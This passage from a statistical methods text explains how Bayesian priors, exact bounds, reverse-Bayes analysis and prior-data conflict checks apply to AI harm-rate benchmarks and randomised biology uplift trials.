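Each clean family therefore counts as about 12 independent prompts, compared with seven under the shortcut. The whole evaluation counts as about 257, and the sceptic's probability is 53%. That probability is far below 95% with either correction, but the gap between 36% and 53% is large enough that evaluators should state which method they used.

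### A claim about a much rarer harm

For catastrophic harm, a threshold of 0.5% would be far too high. Suppose the claim is that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times stricter. To keep the two readers' initial doubts the same, the evaluators make each prior worth 50 times as many prompts. The sceptical prior becomes Beta(2, 4998), with a mean of 4 in 10,000, and the enthusiastic prior becomes Beta(0.1, 4999.9).

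| Prior | Before | After 0 harms in 520 | After 1 harm in 520 | Clean prompts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 9.0% | 10.6% | 1.9% | about 42,400 |
| Uniform | 0.01% | 5.1% | 0.1% | about 30,000 |
| Enthusiastic | 94.1% | 94.7% | 38% | about 800 |

The 520 clean prompts barely change either reader's belief in the claim. They multiply its odds by 1.2 for the sceptic and 1.1 for the enthusiast, compared with 45 in the earlier case. If the harm rate were 4 in 10,000, as the sceptic expects, a clean result would occur 81% of the time, so it is very weak evidence against that rate.

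Each posterior probability comes almost entirely from the prior. A developer that published only the enthusiastic analysis could truthfully write that, after 520 prompts without a harmful reply, the probability of the claim was about 95%. Readers would probably attribute that figure to the test results, although the probability was already 94% before anyone ran the prompts. If the required probability had been 94%, the claim would have passed without any evaluation. Reporting both priors, with the probabilities before and after the evaluation, makes the prior's influence obvious.

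The evaluation is too small to support the claim under any plausible sceptical prior. The priors above each carry as much weight as 5,000 prompts, which may be too strong. A sceptic whose prior carried the weight of only 100 prompts would update more. To give the claim an initial probability of 9%, this reader would need to expect an average harm rate of 0.55%, and 520 clean prompts would then raise the probability to only 24%.

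### The evidential limit of a clean benchmark

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion without a full prior, by comparing two possible harm rates. Let $p_u$ be an unacceptable rate and $p_s = r\,p_u$ an acceptable one, where $r = 0.5$ means that the acceptable rate is half the other. A clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n p_u (1-r)}.$$

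With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, so the odds fall by less than a quarter. To reduce $\Lambda_0$ to a chosen level $\tau$, evaluators need about $-\ln\tau / [p_u(1-r)]$ prompts, which means ten times as many prompts for a harm that is ten times rarer.

Kaur tabulates the requirements for $r = 0.5$. The second row concerns false certification, the probability that a model with the stated harm rate produces no harmful replies.

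| What a clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, none has enough, since the largest contains 2,100 prompts. Kaur argues that safety benchmarks work well for common harms and fail only for rare ones, so critics are wrong to dismiss them altogether.

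The same formula gives a boundary below which no affordable benchmark is informative. If evaluators can run at most $N_{\max}$ independent prompts, a clean result can reach the level $\tau$ only for harm rates above

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, even halving the odds requires a harm rate above about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this, because nobody has measured the rates well. The ceiling also depends on an assumed cost of testing, so cheaper automated testing would raise it. However, it may be harder to make prompts independent than to run more of them. With a design effect of 3.4, 100,000 prompts would provide only as much information as about 29,000 independent ones.

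A stricter grader or more skilled testers can help more than extra prompts. A stricter grader also counts borderline replies, which raises the measured rate and can bring a harm back above the boundary, though it then measures a broader kind of harm. Skilled testers can get more evidence from each attempt. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign has hypothetical success rates of 90% against dangerous models and 10% against acceptable ones. If it fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%.

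### When one harm outweighs a clean result

One harmful reply in *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The factor $1/r$ comes from the harmful reply, which is twice as probable under the higher rate when $r = 0.5$. The rest comes from the harmless replies, which favour the lower rate. A clean result and a single harm carry equal evidence, in opposite directions, when $n p_u(1-r) = \ln(1/r) - n p_u(1-r)$. Solving for the rate gives

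$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. For rarer harms, one harmful reply is the stronger evidence. When the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.95, while a clean result divides them by only 1.03.

Kaur correctly describes the clean result as the stronger evidence for more common harms, but this is easy to misread. Once the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%, a single harm in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because more harms would be expected at the higher rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and one harm divides them by about 7.

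This comparison understates how much a single harmful reply can change an enthusiast's view. With $r = 0.5$, one harmful reply can at most double the odds of the unacceptable rate, because there are only two possible rates and one is twice the other. The enthusiast in the rare-harm example also gives weight to rates thousands of times below the threshold, and one harmful reply is overwhelming evidence against those. It cuts the odds of the claim by a factor of about 27, lowering its probability from 94% to 38%.

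### The exact upper bound

Evaluators can also report a clean result without a prior. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The rule of three, $3/n$, gives nearly the same answer, 0.58%, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

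This formula is short but easy to get wrong. In one of the *Letters to the Editor* by Browne and Eddings (2002) about Winkler's paper, Browne complained that few people outside statistics knew the exact calculation, then gave it as $1 - 0.95^{1/n}$. For 520 prompts, that version gives a bound of 0.01%, which is nearly 60 times too low and would appear to support the 1-in-10,000 claim. Winkler corrected the formula in a printed reply.

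Reports should also state whether the bound is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 at the 95% level and gives an upper bound of 0.71% for 520 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval because exact intervals tend to be too wide. But for 0 in 520, the two-sided Wilson interval has an upper limit of 0.73%, slightly above the exact one.

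The exact bound is enough, without a prior, when it falls well below the threshold. The bound of 0.57% would support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, and the reader with the Beta(2, 98) prior would give that claim a probability of 98.6%. The bound is also enough, again without a prior, to show that an evaluation is much too small. A bound of 0.57% is 57 times the 1-in-10,000 threshold, so 520 prompts cannot settle whether the harm rate is below that threshold.

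The two priors are more useful when the bound is close to the threshold or when readers have relevant earlier evidence. The exact bound first supports the 0.5% claim at 598 clean prompts, one more than the uniform prior requires, because it equals the bound a uniform prior would give with one fewer prompt. A reader who has seen comparable models fail 2% of the time needs 848 clean prompts, but the exact bound does not account for that experience.

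An upper bound is also a poor input for further calculations. If users send 200,000 relevant requests a year, the upper bound of 0.57% gives about 1,150 harmful replies. The posterior means give about 645 for the sceptic and 32 for the enthusiast, and expected costs should be calculated from these.

Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which a supposedly cautious bound gave false reassurance. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her probability of having the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was set by the rule of three, and 5.3% if it was set to the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice. Assuming a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss. The same could happen with an AI system that monitors for misuse,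 if its operators used an upper bound on the false-alarm rate to decide how seriously to take the first alarm.

In another of the letters, Eddings proposed intervals that use the likelihood function but no prior, and suggested publishing the whole function so that readers could choose their own intervals. Winkler agreed that experimenters should publish it, but replied that decisions usually require a posterior, which many readers could not calculate. He advised experimenters to choose a prior, report the posterior, and show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors. For a clean result the likelihood is $(1-\theta)^{520}$, so an evaluator who publishes the counts and both posteriors meets both requests.

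### Harm rates that differ between prompts

A test that samples one reply per prompt can miss prompts that only sometimes draw a harmful reply. If a prompt draws one 1 time in 20, a single attempt will miss the problem 95% of the time. Results can also depend on model settings such as temperature, where a higher value makes the model's choice of words more random. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one fixed prompt and saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A clean result at 0.7 would therefore have been poor evidence about the model's behaviour at 1.0.

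Another weakness of sampling is that the lower bound on the harm rate is always zero when no harms are observed. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this by searching for harmful replies directly and adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the grader is right, the total is a guaranteed lower bound, because any harmful replies the search misses would only add to it. If the total exceeds the threshold for that prompt, the claim is false under any prior. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack.

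Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal rates varied across the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their paper, *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, describes the same research as the study by Kher and colleagues. With randomness switched off, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused 98 of the requests. The researchers then switched randomness on, sampled 50 replies to each request, and gave each refusal rate a Jeffreys prior. The most probable number of requests that the model refused more than 95% of the time was 94. Four of the requests it refused on the single attempt without randomness therefore probably had refusal rates of 95% or lower, and at least one of the 100 had a refusal rate near zero.

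The number of replies needed depends on the threshold. Longjohn and colleagues found that the adaptive sampling method described earlier saved no replies on JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%. With a threshold of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer replies to match the accuracy that equal sampling reached with 50 replies per request.

The choice of prior also matters more here than in the pooled analysis, because each request has its own prior and only a few replies to outweigh it. If a model refuses a request in all ten trials, the probability that its true refusal rate for that request exceeds 95% is 43% under a uniform prior, about 70% under the Jeffreys prior and 94% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). Longjohn and colleagues reran the analysis with five symmetric priors across this range. With five replies to each of 100 requests, the average error in the estimated number of reliably refused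 requests was 60 requests larger under the worst prior than under the best. On three other benchmarks, where results were less one-sided, the difference was below five.

A safety claim about every request needs far more data than a claim about the average across requests. With a uniform prior, 58 clean replies are enough to be 95% sure that one request has a harm rate below 5%. To be 95% sure that all 100 requests have rates below 5%, with a separate uniform prior for each, evaluators would need 147 clean replies per request, or 14,700 in total. A hierarchical model could reduce that number, but it could also hide a single request with a high harm rate.

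## Worked example with a small randomised uplift trial

The randomised uplift trial is the AI safety evaluation most like a clinical trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who gets access to a model, and score everyone on the same task. The control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, so the trial measures what the model adds to a search engine. *Uplift* can mean any gain in human performance from AI access (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026), but safety researchers worry mainly about gains that create risk.

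Someone who expects a large uplift in this trial is sceptical about safety, so the tables below label readers by whether they doubt or expect uplift.

### Three uplift trials

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without them. The trial followed a run of surprising test scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 one OpenAI model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory skill. The trial gave participants 39 four-hour sessions, and the people assessing their samples did not know who had used a model. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

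Contamination of the control group is a greater risk in an uplift trial than in most drug trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that members of the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. That would make the two groups more alike and help a developer who wants to show no uplift. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

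The effect was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) in favour of novices with models. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds.

Anthropic has run smaller trials with trained scientists. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5, an even older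 model, averaged 5.6 failures. They had four days instead of three, so the extra time or luck could explain why they did better than the Opus 4.6 group.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the assisted group had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. That benchmark measures protocol quality, so a group that could meet it unaided would do so even with no uplift.

Uplift trials take a lot of work, and Anthropic says it may omit them for models that do not push the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on expert ratings and team exercises for its human-run biology tests. In one exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but there was no unassisted group to check this against.

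### The probability of uplift for each reader

The formula from clinical trials applies to any effect whose estimate is roughly normal. For success or failure, the usual scale is the logarithm of the odds ratio. If $s_1$ people succeed and $f_1$ fail with the model, and $s_0$ succeed and $f_0$ fail without it, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\log\frac{s_1/f_1}{s_0/f_0}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac1{s_1}+\frac1{f_1}+\frac1{s_0}+\frac1{f_0}}.$$

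For graded work, researchers can divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores.

Let $z$ be the estimate divided by its standard error, and let $r$ be the prior's weight divided by the weight of the data. The design formula makes $r$ equal to 0.257 for a trial that reached its planned size, and 1.03 for one that reached a quarter of it. If $t$ is a threshold measured in standard errors, the probability that the true effect exceeds it is

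$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z+c\sqrt r}{\sqrt{1+r}}-t\sqrt{1+r}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $c$ is 0 for the reader who doubts uplift and $c$ is 1.645 for the reader who expects it. For any uplift at all, $t$ is zero. With $z=1$ in a full-sized trial, the doubter's figure is $\Phi(1/1.121)=\Phi(0.89)$, or 81%.

A safety claim also needs a threshold for material uplift. In the table, this is half the effect the designers wanted to detect, which is 1.62 standard errors in a full-sized trial and 0.81 in a quarter-sized one.

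| Result | Any uplift: doubts it | Any uplift: expects it | Material uplift: doubts it | Material uplift: expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 50% | 95% | 21% | 79% |
| Planned size, *z* = 0 | 50% | 77% | 3% | 14% |
| Planned size, *z* = 1 | 81% | 95% | 18% | 43% |
| Planned size, *z* = 2 | 96% | 99% | 49% | 76% |
| Quarter size, *z* = 0 | 50% | 88% | 12% | 51% |
| Quarter size, *z* = 1 | 76% | 97% | 33% | 76% |
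| Quarter size, *z* = 2 | 92% | 99.5% | 60% | 92% |

For the same $z$, the doubter is less sure of any uplift after a small trial than after a large one, but more sure of material uplift. This is because the same $z$ corresponds to a larger estimate in a smaller trial. An estimate two standard errors above zero is 62% of the target effect in the full-sized trial and 123% of it in the quarter-sized one.

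Anthropic's protocol trial falls close to the bottom rows. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, the standard error of the standardised difference is $\sqrt{1/12+1/6}=0.5$. A trial designed to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally considered large, would need 33 people per group. Anthropic's trial provides about 24% as much information as that. If participants were randomly assigned and the result was two standard errors above zero, the doubter would be 92% sure that the model helps, but would estimate the difference at about half a standard deviation, compared with a raw estimate of one.

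### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

By the usual standard, a result is not statistically significant if $z$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. After a result in that range from a full-sized trial, the person who expects uplift could put the probability of material uplift anywhere from 0.2% to 75%. A developer who reports only that a difference was not significant therefore tells this person very little.

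The reader who expects uplift is also hard to reassure. To bring this reader's probability of material uplift down to 5%, a full-sized trial would need a $z$ of −0.64 or lower, meaning that people with the model did worse than people without it. If the groups did equally well, the trial would need to be about two-thirds larger than planned to reach 5%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state clearly what an uplift study does and does not have the power to detect, and a calculation like this one would provide that information.

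In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students who answered questions about biological threats with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. After correcting for the number of outcomes it tested, OpenAI reported that these differences were not statistically significant. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that the correction made a worrying result look harmless.

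A researcher who tests many outcomes will find some differences by luck, and the correction is meant to guard against this. With ten outcomes, the standard version raises the required $z$ from 1.96 to 2.81. That protects a drug regulator from approving a useless drug, but in a safety evaluation it makes a danger harder to detect. In a full-sized trial, a $z$ of 2.5 would fail the corrected test even though it would leave the doubter 98.7% sure of some uplift. The doubter should be less sure than that if the researchers picked the outcome because it was the most striking of ten. A prior that links the ten outcomes would handle this problem better than a stricter cutoff, because it would pull the estimates towards each other without turning a probable danger into a reported null result.

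### The laboratory trial under both priors

Hong and colleagues report the figures needed to apply the method in full. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, which gives an odds ratio of 2.93 and a log odds ratio of 1.074. Dividing the log odds ratio by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.653 for both priors. The sceptical prior is centred on zero and the enthusiastic prior on 1.074.

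The second prior is close to what experts and experienced forecasters predicted in a companion survey. They expected completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, an odds ratio of 2.7.

The observed log odds ratio was −0.25, with a standard error of 0.69. The doubter's posterior mean is

$$\frac{-0.25/0.69^2}{1/0.69^2+1/0.653^2}\approx-0.12,$$

and the same arithmetic gives 0.45 for the reader who expected uplift. The table takes an odds ratio of 2 as the threshold for material uplift. At the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds would raise it to 12.3%.

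| True effect | Doubts uplift: before → after | Reference prior: after | Expects uplift: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any uplift | 50% → 40% | 36% | 95% → 83% |
| Odds ratio above 2 | 14% → 4% | 9% | 72% → 30% |
| Odds ratio above 2.93 | 5% → 0.6% | 3% | 50% → 9% |

These figures are approximate, because the normal formula is rough when only nine people succeed. The reader who expected uplift has changed their mind, but only partly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "a large effect" means the one the trial was designed to detect, since even this reader is now 91% sure that the true effect is smaller. But the reader is only 70% sure that there is "no material uplift", far below a requirement of 95%.

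The trial met its recruitment target but produced only nine completions, when its designers had expected about 44. Completions supply most of the information here, as deaths do in a survival trial. Judged by the standard error on the log-odds scale, the trial provided about 30% of the planned information, and each prior carries slightly more weight than the data.

Hong and colleagues tried to get more information from the trial by pooling all five tasks in a hierarchical model with weakly informative priors. They chose this analysis after seeing the results. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence alone, the probability of benefit was 78%, compared with 36% from the completion counts with a reference prior. Choosing which results to pool changed the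 probability of benefit by about as much as choosing between the sceptical and enthusiastic priors.

Measuring partial progress is another way to learn more from the same participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study, argues that researchers should record success at many points along a procedure and stop treating uplift as "a single binary inference". For 21 of the 22 steps monitored in the larger trial, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

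The most suggestive single result came from the cell-growing task, at which 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of the other 76. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.059, Fisher's exact test). It would have been significant under the test the team first registered, which would have given a *p*-value of about 0.04. The team switched tests before seeing who was in which group, because it expected too few successes for the original test to be reliable.

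With the same priors as before, the doubter is 94% sure that models help with this task, and the reader who expects uplift is 99% sure. Their probabilities for an odds ratio above 2 are 22% and 49%. Some caution is due because this task was one of four secondary outcomes. If the models had no effect and the results on the four tasks were independent, at least one task would show a difference this large in favour of the models about 16% of the time.

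The results also apply only to the models of mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what they did in one task. Only 29 people in the model group used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The original coding had suggested that 56 chose the right materials and that most of them then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A reader building a prior for a newer model from this trial should therefore discount the trial heavily, and should probably shift the prior towards more uplift.

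### Working backwards from a result

Readers who reject both priors can ask how sceptical someone would have to be to remain unconvinced, which statisticians call reverse-Bayes analysis. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception more than 70 years ago. If a person correctly guesses 20 random digits in a row, the odds that they have extrasensory perception rise by a factor of $10^{20}$. Anyone who still thinks they probably don't have it must have started with odds below 1 in $10^{20}$, and can be asked to justify those odds.

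Matthews developed the idea for clinical results about 20 years before that review, and later named it the Analysis of Credibility. Suppose a sceptic's prior is centred on zero and worth $n_0$ observations, while the trial has $m$. The sceptic's posterior mean is $z/\sqrt{1+n_0/m}$ posterior standard deviations from zero. Setting this equal to 1.96, so that the 95% credible interval just touches zero, gives

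$$\frac{n_0}{m}=\left(\frac{z}{1.96}\right)^2-1.$$

At $z=2$, a prior worth only 4% of the trial can overturn the result. The prior must be worth 63% of the trial at $z=2.5$ and 134% at $z=3$. The standard sceptical prior from clinical trials, worth 25.7% of a full-sized trial, overturns the result unless $z$ is at least 2.2.

The cell-growing result was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Of these, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, which gives a $z$ of 2.12. The formula gives 17% of the sample, so a sceptical prior worth only about 22 imaginary participants, with no difference between the groups, would make the result non-significant. The analysis also leaves out people who dropped out, so the groups are no longer determined by randomisation alone.

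The computer-based study is much harder to dismiss. Its interval implies a $z$ of nearly 6, and a sceptical prior would have to be worth about eight times the study to overturn it. The Analysis of Credibility also expresses this as a limit on belief. If $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the 95% interval on the log scale, the sceptic's own 95% prior interval must extend no further from zero than

$$\frac{(U-L)^2}{4\sqrt{UL}}.$$

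For this study the limit is 0.169, or an odds ratio of 1.18. A reader could remain unconvinced only if they were already 95% sure that models change the odds of success by less than about a fifth. This calculation accounts only for sampling error, so a sceptic could still object to how the study chose its tasks or counted several answers from one person.

For cases where no earlier evidence exists to judge the required prior, Matthews proposed that a result should count as credible by itself only if the estimate lies outside the 95% interval of the sceptical prior needed to overturn it. This requires a *p*-value of at most 0.013. Held later lowered this threshold to 0.0056 by allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate. On the scale used here, Held's rule requires the sceptic's prior to carry at least as much information as the trial. The computer-based result passes both rules, and the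 cell-growing result fails both.

Critics of reverse-Bayes analysis complain that it lets people choose a prior to get the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that the calculation only identifies the prior that a conclusion depends on, and that someone still has to compare that prior with outside evidence.

For results that are not significant, the method's counterpart is the advocacy prior, which is just strong enough to make such a result credible. It is less informative because, by construction, the advocate is already 97.5% sure that the effect is positive. For the cell-growing task with all 153 participants, an advocacy prior equivalent to less than 2% of the trial's data is enough to make the result credible, but most of the certainty in the conclusion would come from the prior.

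For a claim of "no material uplift", it is more useful to calculate which readers would accept it. Suppose readers of the laboratory trial hold priors with the same standard deviation as before, 0.653, but with different centres. After the trial, a reader would be 95% sure that the true odds ratio is below 2 only if they had expected an odds ratio of no more than 1.06, so the result establishes the claim only for people who already expected almost no uplift.

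A larger trial could convince the other readers. If 6.6% of people in each group completed the tasks, the reader who expected an odds ratio of 2.93 would need a trial with about 307 people per group to accept the claim. If 30% completed them, 90 per group would be enough. Choosing a task that more people finish therefore makes the trial much cheaper, but success at an easier task is weaker evidence about the harder ones that a real attacker would face.

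## Checking whether the data contradict the prior

A prior also forecasts the results, so the results can count against it. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) distinguish two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The first is that the sampling model is wrong, for instance because it treats related prompts as independent. The second, which they call prior-data conflict, is that the model is right but the prior puts most of its probability on harm rates that would make the observed data surprising.

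### Turning a prior into a forecast

The usual check comes from Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*. The analyst first calculates how probable each possible result was under the prior, then adds up the probabilities of the results at least as extreme as the observed one. A small total indicates conflict. For a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and *n* independent prompts, the probability of exactly *k* harmful replies is

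$$m(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,\,b)}.$$

In the running example, the sceptic's prior is Beta(2, 98), so the sceptic expects about ten harmful replies to 520 prompts. The probability of none is

$$m(0)=\frac{98\times 99}{618\times 619}=0.025.$$

This is much higher than the 0.003% that someone certain of a 2% harm rate would calculate, because the sceptic also gives some probability to lower rates.

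We can test the enthusiast's prior, Beta(0.1, 99.9), against the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 harmful replies to 328 prompts. Under this prior, the expected number of harmful replies to 328 prompts is about 0.33. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three harmful replies are 86.43%, 6.64%, 2.80% and 1.51%, which leaves 2.6% for four or more.

With a cutoff of 5%, the sceptic's prior conflicts with the clean result in 520 prompts, to which the enthusiast gave a probability of 83%. The enthusiast's prior conflicts with the harms found in 328 prompts, where the sceptic gave four or fewer harms a probability of 42%.

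### Four versions of the check

The answer depends on what counts as "at least as extreme". The calculations above use one tail of the distribution: unexpectedly good results under the sceptical prior and unexpectedly bad results under the enthusiastic one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues' 1994 paper includes a version that doubles the smaller tail. With its normal priors, the forecast for the observed effect is normal with mean $\delta_0$ and variance $\sigma^2(1/n_0+1/m)$. In the neutron trial, doubling the smaller tail gave a probability of 0.14 under the clinicians' prior. For the bowel cancer trial, the paper instead quotes a single tail, a 4% chance of a result at least that high under the sceptical prior.

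Evans and Moshonov instead add up the probabilities of all results that were no more probable than the observed one. For a symmetric bell curve, this is the same as doubling the tail probability, but forecasts of rare harms are skewed. Under the sceptic's prior, a count of zero has a probability of 2.5%. Every count from 17 upwards is less probable than that, and together they add 19%. The total is 21%, which is far from a conflict.

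Penn's software, bayprior, uses a normal approximation by default. Its formula divides the distance between the prior mean and the observed rate by their combined standard deviation. Here are all four versions on the two results:

| Version of the check | Sceptic, 0 harms in 520 | Enthusiast, 4 harms in 328 |
|---|---|---|
| One tail | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Twice the smaller tail | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| All results no more probable | 21% | 2.6% |
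| Normal approximation | 15% | 10% |

At a 5% cutoff, the first version shows two conflicts, the third shows one, and the other two show none. The normal approximation is the least suitable for rare harms, partly because the usual standard error is zero when no harms are observed. Evaluators should instead use the exact distribution, which Penn's software supports.

The one-tailed version suits this pair of priors because each reader has an obvious direction of surprise, which evaluators can state before the test. It would be a mistake to apply it to the uniform prior, which makes all 521 possible counts equally probable and so gives a clean result a lower tail of 1 in 521, or 0.2%. Evans and Moshonov's version never finds a conflict with the uniform prior for a harm rate, and they consider this a necessary property of a prior meant to carry no information. Evaluators need to name their preferred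 version in advance, since they could otherwise use the table to choose whether to find a conflict.

### A surprised sceptic and a surprised developer

The probabilities are almost the same, but the two conflicts have different implications. The sceptic's 2% is a limit of reasonable opinion, so if the model is much safer than that, the results should surprise the sceptic.

Penn demonstrates this with an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients (45%) responded to treatment. The check gave a *p*-value of 0.026 for a sceptical prior with a mean of 20%, 0.5 for the pooled opinion of two experts, and 1 for an enthusiastic prior. Penn describes the sceptical prior as "a stress test by design" and does not treat the conflict as a problem with the trial's conclusion.

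That interpretation is right, but the result depends on where the example centred its priors. The trial's null hypothesis was a response rate of 30%, and the sceptical prior's mean was ten points lower. With the same spread and a mean of 30%, the *p*-value would have been about 0.18, which would not indicate a conflict. The enthusiastic prior's mean was 45%, the same as the observed rate, so its *p*-value had to be 1. In a real trial, readers should ask whether the analyst chose that mean before seeing the data.

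A conflict with a developer's prior is more serious if the developer has presented that prior as its actual belief. The enthusiast in the running example forecast a harm rate of 0.1% and then saw 1.2%, so readers have reason to give the developer's next forecast less weight. Some statisticians argue that a sincere personal belief doesn't need to be checked against the data, because a conflict would not oblige anyone to abandon it. Evans and Moshonov reply that other people who use the analysis would still want to know about the conflict.

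The check matters most when an overconfident prior would let a bad system pass. *Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022), a guide for people who test government systems, gives an example in which a system must succeed more than 90% of the time and the testers require a 90% posterior probability that it does. The prior is Beta(99, 1), which has a mean of 99% and carries as much weight as 100 trials. With this prior, the system passes even if it succeeds in only 85% of 80 trials. Box's check rejects the prior at the 5% level after 20, 40 or 80 trials with that success rate. Evaluators who accept a safety claim under a prior that conflicts with the data should therefore report the acceptance and the conflict in the same sentence.

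### What to do about a conflict

Evaluators should check the data first, because an error there can look like a bad prior. They can recheck the grading and look for related prompts. Suppose the design effect is 3.4, as in the earlier example. The clean result is then equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the sceptic's probability of seeing no harm rises from 2.5% to 15%. The four harms in 328 prompts become roughly one in 96, and the enthusiast's probability of at least one harm in 96 is 6.5%. Both probabilities are now above 5%, so neither result conflicts with its prior at that level, and the apparent conflicts may have come from counting the same evidence several times.

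If the data are sound, the next step is to check whether the conflict affects the decision. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the posterior with one from a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference has no practical importance. After 0 harms in 520, the probability that the harm rate is below 0.5% is 81.5% under the sceptical prior and 92.7% under the uniform prior. After 4 harms in 328, it is 15% under the enthusiastic prior and 2.6% under the uniform prior. All four probabilities are below the required 95%, so neither conflict changes the decision. The reports should still mention both conflicts, because a reader with a different requirement might decide differently.

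When the conflict does affect the decision, evaluators can collect more data. Evans and Moshonov consider this scientifically justifiable, but find it hard to justify changing the prior just to avoid the conflict. Spiegelhalter and colleagues prescribe no action, because the right one depends on the circumstances.

### Stale evidence from an older model

A conflict can also show that evidence from an earlier model no longer applies. The FDA's draft guidance lists recency among the factors that determine how relevant data are, and developers may change a model several times a year.

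The enthusiast's prior matches the earlier example, in which an older model gave one harmful reply in 1,000 prompts and that result was discounted to a tenth of its weight. At full weight, the prior would be Beta(1, 999), and the probability of four or more harmful replies in 328 prompts would fall from 2.6% to 0.4%. Giving the old result more weight makes its conflict with the new data clearer in this case, but also increases its influence on the posterior. If the developer reports only the posterior, readers may not learn that the new model behaved differently from the old one.

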